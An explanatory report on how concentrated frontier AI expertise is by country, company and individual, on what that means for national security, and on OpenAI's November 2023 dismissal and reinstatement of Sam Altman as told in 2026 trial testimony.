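# Concentration of frontier AI expertise in a few people and what it means for national security

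## What frontier AI expertise is and why governments care who holds it

Frontier AI expertise is the skill and judgment needed to build, test and secure the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including unpublished knowledge. Much of it is in frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

Governments funded or guided the early work on radar, satellite navigation and nuclear technology, but mostly did not do so for AI. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security acknowledged that private companies hold much of the relevant scientific and engineering skill. Vivek Chilukuri contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb in government laboratories, in *Noteworthy* (2024), an annotated copy of the memorandum published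 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The AI companies advance the technology, govern themselves and sell mostly to other private customers.

That arrangement raises the problem of key-person dependence, which is the degree to which an organization's or a country's capability would fall if particular people left, refused to work or could no longer do so. A person's fame is a poor guide to how much depends on them. An organization depends little on a celebrated researcher whose deputy could take over next week, but it may depend a good deal, at least temporarily, on an obscure engineer who alone understands why a training run keeps failing.

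### What the staff do, and how much of it nobody writes down

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. This first stage, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of text and computing power, or compute. Before it starts, researchers choose what to train and how.

They choose mostly by experiment. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which publishes open AI models and tools, built a small model with three billion weights. The team tried each proposed change in a short, cheap run and kept it only if it helped. Testing every change would cost too much, and changes interact, so the skill lies in picking the experiments worth running. The results often contradict intuition. For example, training on a huge archive of scientific papers can make small models worse, even though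 such text seems ideal.

The long training run comes next, and it may go wrong in ways the small experiments did not predict. The Hugging Face team restarted its main run after a trillion tokens (fragments of words), about a tenth of the planned eleven trillion. Staff watch for sudden jumps in the error rate, faults in the data supply and bugs in the code that splits the calculation across chips. Published papers usually present the choices that worked and leave out these problems.

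Still, a fair amount of this know-how is public. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, covers preparing data, dividing work among processors, saving progress and restarting automatically after a crash. A patient person with access to a supercomputer can learn a lot without working at a frontier lab.

Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into something that follows instructions or works through hard problems, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Good ideas can matter a great deal at this stage. The techniques behind "reasoning" models, developed around September 2024, let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

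Other staff evaluate and secure the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing nonprofit METR, describes company policies on how developers check for severe risks and what security and deployment safeguards they apply. Evaluators need judgment too, because when a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, they have to decide whether it lacks the skill or they tested it badly. Security staff protect the weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model. They also try to protect the methods, which is harder.

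All this work involves tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and documents do not fully convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sorted the tacit knowledge missing from AI papers into three kinds: details that authors assume readers know from earlier work, intuition gained from running code and seeing how it fails, and the shared habits of a research community. They then built an AI system that studied related papers and code, ran its own attempts and corrected them. Across 40 papers, its implementations performed on average within about 10 percent of the official ones. So some knowledge that seems tacit is only unwritten, and an outsider can recover it by trial and error. But trial and error is too expensive at the scale of a frontier training run. A lab probably depends most on people with previous experience when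 choosing experiments and diagnosing problems in the largest runs.

### The argument from the atomic bomb

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge matters for national security concerns nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) challenged the common view that the bomb, once invented, cannot be uninvented. They accepted that textbook physics would survive, but argued that if design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

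Part of their evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), is the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the technical staff numbered around 3,000. The physicists had underestimated the engineering, which included casting explosives without cracks, setting them off at the same instant, and shaping a metal that nobody had handled in quantity.

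MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but insisted that they still needed judgment to know which results to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook covering the whole craft and found that he could not. Newcomers took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

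The spread of the atomic bomb is a third body of evidence. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

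This evidence is not conclusive. The Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The foreign programs' first tests all seem to have worked, which is hard to explain if the skill is very local. Some of the interviewees were also resisting a ban on nuclear testing at the time, so they had reason to stress how much experience mattered. The two researchers conceded that later programs benefit from knowing how hard the task is, that civilian nuclear work teaches some of the same skills, and that a crude weapon might need less of them. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, makes a more modest claim that seems about right: a program without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but probably does not stop.

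The argument applies to AI only if the decisive knowledge is hard to pass on in words, as a bomb designer's craft was, and often it is not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, found that some of the most valuable ideas in the field are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

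Practice would also have to be rare and expensive, as nuclear tests were. Bomb designers also could not put instruments where they most wanted measurements without spoiling the bomb. AI researchers can record nearly everything that happens in a training run, and they can do small runs every day. Only the largest runs are similarly rare.

Finally, the skill would have to stay with people instead of passing into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which once required a technician with "golden hands" but can now be done with a machine that any laboratory can buy. AI know-how similarly moves into software and published designs. Hugging Face notes that the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 started from the architecture of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, and so inherited what others had learned.

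The nuclear argument therefore applies to AI in a weaker form. Losing experienced people could slow a lab or a country at the frontier, but it is much less likely to leave them unable to build good models.

### Office and scarcity

Individuals get influence over frontier AI from two sources, formal authority and staff leverage. Formal authority comes from holding an office. A chief executive can stop a training run by refusing to fund it, even without being able to write the code. Staff leverage comes from being hard to replace and able to credibly threaten to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and he got his job back.

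Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that staff leverage is the stronger of the two. It repeats one technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That estimate is hearsay, and the essay grants that the number has grown. It also concedes that staff leverage has a large limit, since leaders control the money for training runs, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and possibly no single employee could block a release.

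The distinction matters for policy because governments need different tools to influence company leaders and researchers. A government can issue an order to a company or sign a contract with it, and so reach whoever runs it. Researchers can resign rather than comply, so a government has to influence them through visas, pay, working conditions and persuasion.

### Four separate worries

A country may lose its experts when they emigrate, retire or join a foreign employer. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that there were no more than a few dozen fully experienced American bomb designers and that the number was shrinking fast. When a country loses AI experts, the damage depends on how quickly their remaining colleagues can take over their work.

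*Will a rival obtain what they know?* This can happen without anyone leaving. Fuchs kept working at Los Alamos after he handed over his package, and the laboratory was no less capable. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers of every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. A stolen method helps only a recipient with the compute, data and engineers to use it, so the same leak may be worth little to one country and a great deal to another. The strictest protections include isolated workspaces, limits on travel and government-standard personnel vetting, meaning checks on an employee's background, contacts and conduct. People with other job offers may not accept these measures, and a defense against theft would then make the first problem worse.

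Frontier AI experts may refuse to work with the government or bargain with it. Unlike the weapons designers at Los Alamos, frontier lab staff do not work for the government, and some have opposed military contracts. Executives can also use their authority to refuse. The state therefore cannot count on having a capability just because a company in its country has built it. Whether a refusal harms national security depends on what the government asked for, and a refusal may sometimes protect the public from a bad use of AI.

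An official without independent expertise will struggle to tell a sincere warning from a sales pitch, and may believe too much or too little. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that policymakers could see less and less of the most capable systems as the gap widens between what companies use internally and what they release. Officials would then depend on the companies for the facts as well as the technology. A similar problem arose when bomb designers testified about nuclear testing. They were the people best able to say whether tests were necessary, but their work depended on the tests.

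### The case that people matter less than machines and money

Some evidence suggests that the attention to individuals is misplaced. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. If that is right, a lab with enough chips and capital can survive the loss of almost anyone, and can probably hire a replacement from a poorer rival. Data may also matter more than individual talent. Hugging Face ranks careful selection of training text among the biggest influences on model quality, and estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, Meta's 2024 release. A small team's success does not by itself show that talent is scarce, because many other small teams might be able to do the same work.

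Expertise still matters because somebody has to decide what the compute is for, and the tenfold saving from reasoning techniques shows how much a good idea can save. But ideas spread, and when one person makes a discovery, someone else may have been only a few months from making it too, so the field could well need experts without depending on any particular one.

If chips determine who leads in AI, as a strict version of the compute view holds, then the few executives with formal authority over how the chips are used matter more. Their staff would have less leverage, and there would be less reason to fear that a country could lose its lead because a handful of people resigned.

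Whether a particular episode reveals real dependence on a few people comes down to four questions:

1. Who held the influence: an executive, a board, a single researcher or a large group of staff acting together?
2. What did it rest on? An office, scarce skill, control of money and compute, and public reputation can all produce the same result, and only scarce skill makes a person hard to replace in the technical sense.
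3. What else explains the outcome? Investors, competitors, the law or plain luck may have done most of the work.
4. What could government have done, with powers it had or could reasonably acquire, and at what cost to the research it wanted to protect?

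## How concentrated the expertise is, by country, company and person

The claim that few people hold frontier AI expertise can mean that the experts live in few countries, that they work for few companies, or that there are few of them. One of these can be true without another. If ten thousand experts all worked for two American companies, the expertise would be concentrated by country and company, but neither company would depend much on any one person.

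### Countries

The largest recent count is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a center of the Carnegie Endowment. It covers researchers with papers at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective conferences in AI. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors that year, and the study traces the careers of more than 10,000 of those authors, about 40 percent, from first degree to current employer. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. AI tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

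Between 2022 and 2025 China overtook the United States as the country where the largest share of these researchers work.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-educated researchers in the US for each US-educated researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

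The study uses the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio counts as American. By that definition, 13 percent of the 2025 group are of American origin. The United States keeps 89 percent of the researchers it educates, compared with 77 percent for South Korea and 60 percent for Europe.

The percentages make the American position look worse than it is. NeurIPS accepted only about 2,700 papers in 2022, the year used for the earlier edition of the count, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. If the number of authors grew in step with the number of papers, the number working in the United States rose by more than half even as their share fell, and the number working in China more than tripled. The United States also still attracts more of these researchers than it loses, with a net gain of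 2,145 in the 2025 sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

Established Chinese researchers have not left America in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions from a sample of 2019 NeurIPS authors. In 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. China's gain therefore seems to come mainly from newer researchers who stayed in China. Ma and Yang think the likely reasons are plentiful jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules.

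The 2022 figures are less precise than the later ones. They come from a random sample of 867 authors on 186 papers, for which MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because coauthors often work in the same country, so their data points are not independent. The 2025 sample is larger and has much less sampling error, but its figures could still be biased if authors with complete career histories differ from the rest.

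But other counts show the same pattern. The Economist found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. At another leading conference in April 2026, mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of contributions from the top 50 institutions, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

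The bigger problem is that frontier labs publish little. Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers to Not Work* explains that they have cut back on publishing as they race each other to build the best models. Someone who has spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI or Anthropic may have no conference papers from that time, and so would be missing from the data. The study's ranking of workplaces shows how poorly the sample covers frontier labs. Google came first in 2022, but the top three in 2025 were Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST, none of which is a frontier lab.

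Conference authors can also be compared with lab staff by where they studied. In 2022, 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had graduated from Chinese universities. Only 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a degree from one, according to an Economist analysis cited in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). But half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according to a leaked list mentioned in the same article. The labs evidently differ a lot, so no conference sample can represent all of them.

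The missing people probably make the American share look too small, though no one knows by how much, because most of the leading labs are American and some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish their methods in detail. The Carnegie figures are good evidence about the supply of trained researchers labs can hire from, but much weaker evidence about where the people who can already build a frontier model work.

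### Companies

Roughly six to twelve companies train models at or near the frontier, depending on how far behind the leaders a company can be and still count. Cost keeps the number down. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) estimated that training a frontier-sized model could soon cost close to $1 billion, which would be a serious obstacle even for famous researchers who start their own companies. An expert who moves to a firm without enough chips cannot use their skill at full scale, so some of the apparent concentration of talent is a concentration of money and compute.

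The labs are no longer small. Between the start of 2023 and late that year, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Anthropic had about 950 employees by November 2024, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. In November 2026, Kabir, in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the company's monthly cost at $107,000 per worker. Together with the quarterly bill, that implies a staff of about 5,300.

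Most of these people do not design or train models. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a researcher who worked on the open model Tülu 3, draws on private conversations with leaders at frontier labs. Its main finding is that the core modeling teams stay small as the companies grow. A lab can easily add people to collect data, write tests or build products, but all the improvements have to go into one model, and someone has to make the final decisions about its architecture and data. The author thinks it may be impossible to spread those decisions among many more people. He advises labs to keep know-how from concentrating in individual employees, but concedes that some concentration is unavoidable because the best employees know so much.

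If he is right, Anthropic's nearly eighteen-fold growth since late 2023 may have done little to reduce its dependence on the people who make those decisions. It should have helped more in security, evaluation and data, where a larger staff means more people understand each job.

Formal authority is held by even fewer people than expertise is. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. But a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

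### Individuals

Nobody keeps a register of the people who can lead a frontier training run. The closest public record is the contributor lists that developers include in some model reports. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, its 2023 report on GPT-4 listed about 280 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000.

Contributor lists are useful for tracing where a lab's staff came from, as researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution did for DeepSeek, but they are a poor guide to who is essential. One company may credit everyone who contributed at all, and another may leave people out so that recruiters cannot find them. The GPT-4 list is more informative than most because it groups people by task and names some as leads, for example for the supercomputing work, but a lead may have a deputy who knows just as much.

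The remaining estimates come from insiders and journalists. The best known is the Brookings essay's estimate of about a hundred people. Others appear in *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, a Reuters report reprinted by Gulf Times, and in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025). Sam Altman gave a much higher figure in a television interview, which Ma (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*. The most recent estimate is in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026).

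| Date | Source | Estimate | Who counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Brookings | Maybe 100, and more since | People who know how to make a state-of-the-art model | One unnamed technologist |
| May 2025 | Gulf Times | A few dozen to around 1,000 | Researchers who could make or break a model | Eight unnamed sources |
| July 2025 | Lazarus | About 2,000 | People able to push the boundaries of language models and advanced AI research | Unspecified "estimates" |
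| August 2025 | Ma | Many thousands, probably tens or hundreds of thousands | People capable of the work that might lead to superintelligence | Altman's opinion |
| May 2026 | Mealha | Perhaps a few hundred | People now able to build frontier systems at scale | None given |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, mostly because the estimates describe different groups. Altman was talking about people able to do the work if a company found them, while the lower estimates are closer to the number who have already done it, so both could be right. The people making the estimates may also benefit from particular answers. A researcher looking for a job benefits if employers think such researchers are rare. Altman was losing staff to Meta at the time, and had good reason to say that his rivals were chasing "a few shiny names".

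None of these figures comes from a count, but a rough calculation can show which are plausible. If ten companies train models at or near the frontier, and about fifteen people at each make the decisions on which a large training run depends, then 150 people hold such jobs at any one time. If half of those jobs have changed hands once since 2023, another 75 people have held one, for a total of 225. These inputs are guesses, and counting only overall leaders or including every senior engineer would change the result. But it is hard to pick reasonable inputs that give fewer than a few dozen people or more than one or two thousand. A few hundred seems about right for the number of people with direct experience.

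That number can grow. OpenAI's residency program takes in about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience and trains them for six months. According to Lazarus, nearly all who perform well get a job offer, and everyone offered a job so far has accepted. Anthropic has also hired theoretical physicists because they "learn fast", as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it. These hires support Altman's view that plenty of people have the raw ability, but they do not show how long a newcomer needs before a company would trust them with a frontier training run.

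The number of people needed also depends on how new the work is. The Interconnects article estimates that two to four engineers could apply documented methods like those behind Tülu 3, and that advancing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. So a country that accepts being somewhat behind the frontier depends much less on rare experts than one that wants to lead.

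A government agency could know a few hundred experts by name, warn them about foreign spies and notice when several of them leave. With a hundred thousand, it would have to rely on general policies, such as immigration rules and university funding.

### Price's rule of thumb

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that about half of a field's papers come from a group of authors whose number is the square root of the total. In a field with 100 authors, ten people would write about half of the papers. If the rule held for NeurIPS 2025, about 160 of its 25,677 authors, or 0.6 percent, would have written about half of the papers.

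Price's rule does not seem to fit this conference, so its figure of 160 people is not good evidence for the estimates of a hundred or a few hundred, although the numbers are close. Half of the 5,823 papers is about 2,900, so the 160 people would need to average at least 18 papers each at one conference in one year. A few heads of large research groups may manage that, but it is very unlikely that 160 people do. Price was thinking of output over whole careers, where differences between people have longer to build up. Later tests, including one by Paul Nicholls in 1988, found that the rule often fits real data badly even for whole careers.

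It also counts papers, which is the wrong way to measure expertise. A skilled engineer at a lab may publish nothing, while a professor may be a coauthor on a dozen papers that other people mostly wrote. The general idea that a minority does much of the work is sound, but there is no particular reason to trust the figure of 160.

### Whether output depends on stars

Even an accurate list of the top people would not show how much depends on them. Economists have tested this in other sciences by looking for cases where researchers disappeared for reasons unrelated to how their work was going.

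*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent academic life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. It compared more than 5,000 of their coauthors with similar people whose star coauthors had lived. After a star died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. The loss was greater for coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's. Working in the same place made less difference, so the stars probably contributed ideas more than day-to-day help.

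The 5 to 8 percent measures only the effect on other people, most of whose work carried on. It excludes the papers that the stars themselves would have written. A field may even benefit from a star's death. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at a larger set of 452 deaths. Collaborators published less in the dead scientist's field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive.

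Nazi Germany provides an example of what happens when many experts leave at once, which single deaths cannot show. In 1933 the government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome academics, and universities soon lost roughly 15 percent of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments elsewhere lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to estimate the effects of the dismissals.

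In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that scientists who lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones, did not become less productive, but the departments themselves did much worse. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by only about 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by the early 1960s, but those that lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing star scientists did the most harm, and weaker hiring afterwards helped make the damage last.

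Students suffered too. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010), which covers mathematics, estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in professors' quality raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

These results are less contradictory than they look. The scientists who stayed could do their own work without the colleagues they had lost, but the department lost the work those colleagues would have done, the students they would have taught and the people they would have attracted. This suggests that a frontier lab can usually survive losing one researcher, but that losing a whole group, including those who train newcomers, could harm it for years.

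But losing a key person could hurt a frontier lab more than a university department in some ways and less in others. Lab staff build a single model together, so a missing specialist can hold up the rest, whereas academic scientists mostly choose their own problems and need not stop when a colleague leaves. Outsiders could enter a dead biologist's field because the research was public, but they cannot easily pick up a lab's unpublished methods. AI companies also often lead their rivals by only months, so even a short disruption may matter. On the other hand, a rich lab can hire quickly from its competitors, and it keeps its code and experimental records when people leave. German universities in the 1930s had a harder time recovering because they could not replace the people they had lost with scientists of the same quality, least of all from abroad.

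The comparison between people and buildings applies least well to AI. A mathematician in 1933 could work almost anywhere with paper and a library, but a pre-training researcher can do very little at the frontier without compute. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the differences in performance at the frontier. Losing a tenth of the chips might well hurt AI more than losing a tenth of the researchers, depending on which researchers were lost.

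## Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI, November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI came close to losing almost all its staff at once. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday, and by the next Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. Many people read this as evidence that Altman was indispensable.

Until spring 2026, most of what outsiders knew about the dismissal came from unnamed sources. That spring, the main participants testified under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. On May 18, 2026, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right about Altman.

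### The board's power and its reasons

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, developing AI to benefit humanity, and not to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former law school dean and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

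Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023. By late that year six remained: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four people were now a majority. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

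The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. The first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

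The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever repeated several of her stories without asking the other people involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. One section covered a dispute over whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever conceded that he had known about the dispute only secondhand.

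The other directors also had concerns. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behavior and said the board doubted it could trust what he told them. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

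### The five days

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four directors signed the termination on Thursday, November 16, and named Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call around noon on Friday and announced it about half an hour later. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board. He and three researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, resigned within hours.

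Altman spent the weekend working for his return with help from investors and friends in the industry. The directors heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati, whom the board had just promoted, soon turned against it and tried to rehire both men. At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, recalled her replying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

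The board also briefly considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Toner told her fellow directors about the proposal that Saturday or Sunday. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He joined a call on which Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, said they were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very soon afterwards because of those obstacles, which Sutskever could not specify. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive of the idea than he was, Toner most of all, though his own strong opposition may have affected his memory. He confirmed the talks at the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*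 (2026).

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati. Murati had texted Altman that night that things were going "directionally very bad", and told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit because they just did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

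Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, and the company offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. On Monday, November 20, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to resign and join them unless the board stepped down. It had about 500 signatures that morning and soon passed 700. The usual final count is about 745 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, although Field puts it at more than 750.

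Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

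### Was Altman indispensable?

The executives who confronted the board evidently thought, or at least said, that the company was in danger. Murati still thought so in June 2026, when she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

But the danger in these accounts is that people would leave, and it is hard to find any testimony that OpenAI could not have built its models without Altman's skills. He mainly raised money, made deals and chose priorities, and Murati did not think he was especially good at choosing priorities. In a list of complaints from September 2022, she wrote that constant panic over projects, people and goals created "chaos and churn", and that her teams were always under pressure to change priorities. She asked him to come to her when he did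 not know how a project was going. She was a frustrated subordinate, so her account may be unfair, but the company she described does not sound like one that depended on its chief executive for technical judgment.

When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. News reports at the time said that the dismissal put the sale at risk, and it went ahead after Altman returned. Employees who hoped to sell therefore had a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of him.

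The trial produced little direct evidence about this motive. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his equity, and Sutskever said he had not. On his lawyer's instructions, Sutskever refused to say how much he thought it was worth. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion. His answer covers only that Saturday, two days before he signed the letter, and he may not have been typical of the staff.

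Employees' financial interests explain why they wanted Altman back better than they explain their willingness to leave. If they had all gone to Microsoft, there would have been little left of OpenAI for Thrive to buy. But the threat to leave would protect the sale if it worked, and Microsoft limited their losses if it failed by promising to match their pay. Employees could therefore have signed for financial reasons while hoping never to resign.

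Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about what Altman had done, and that he suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The employees had no more information than he did, and their letter objected to "the process" by which the board had acted. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he told the court the directors were inexperienced, rushed the decision and took poor legal advice.

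Toner blamed Murati for part of the problem. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have helped by telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the directors. Field reports that, in Toner's account, Murati instead waited to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position could decide the outcome.

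The staff might have divided if the board had explained its decision more fully. Most employees heard one vague accusation from directors they rarely saw and a much more vivid account from executives they worked with. But a lack of information cannot explain why Murati and Sutskever, the two best-informed signers of the letter, changed sides. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever had written it up.

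Fear that OpenAI would collapse explains those two signatures much better than admiration for Altman does. Sutskever testified that he supported Altman's return because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed for a similar reason. She told the jury she was afraid that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

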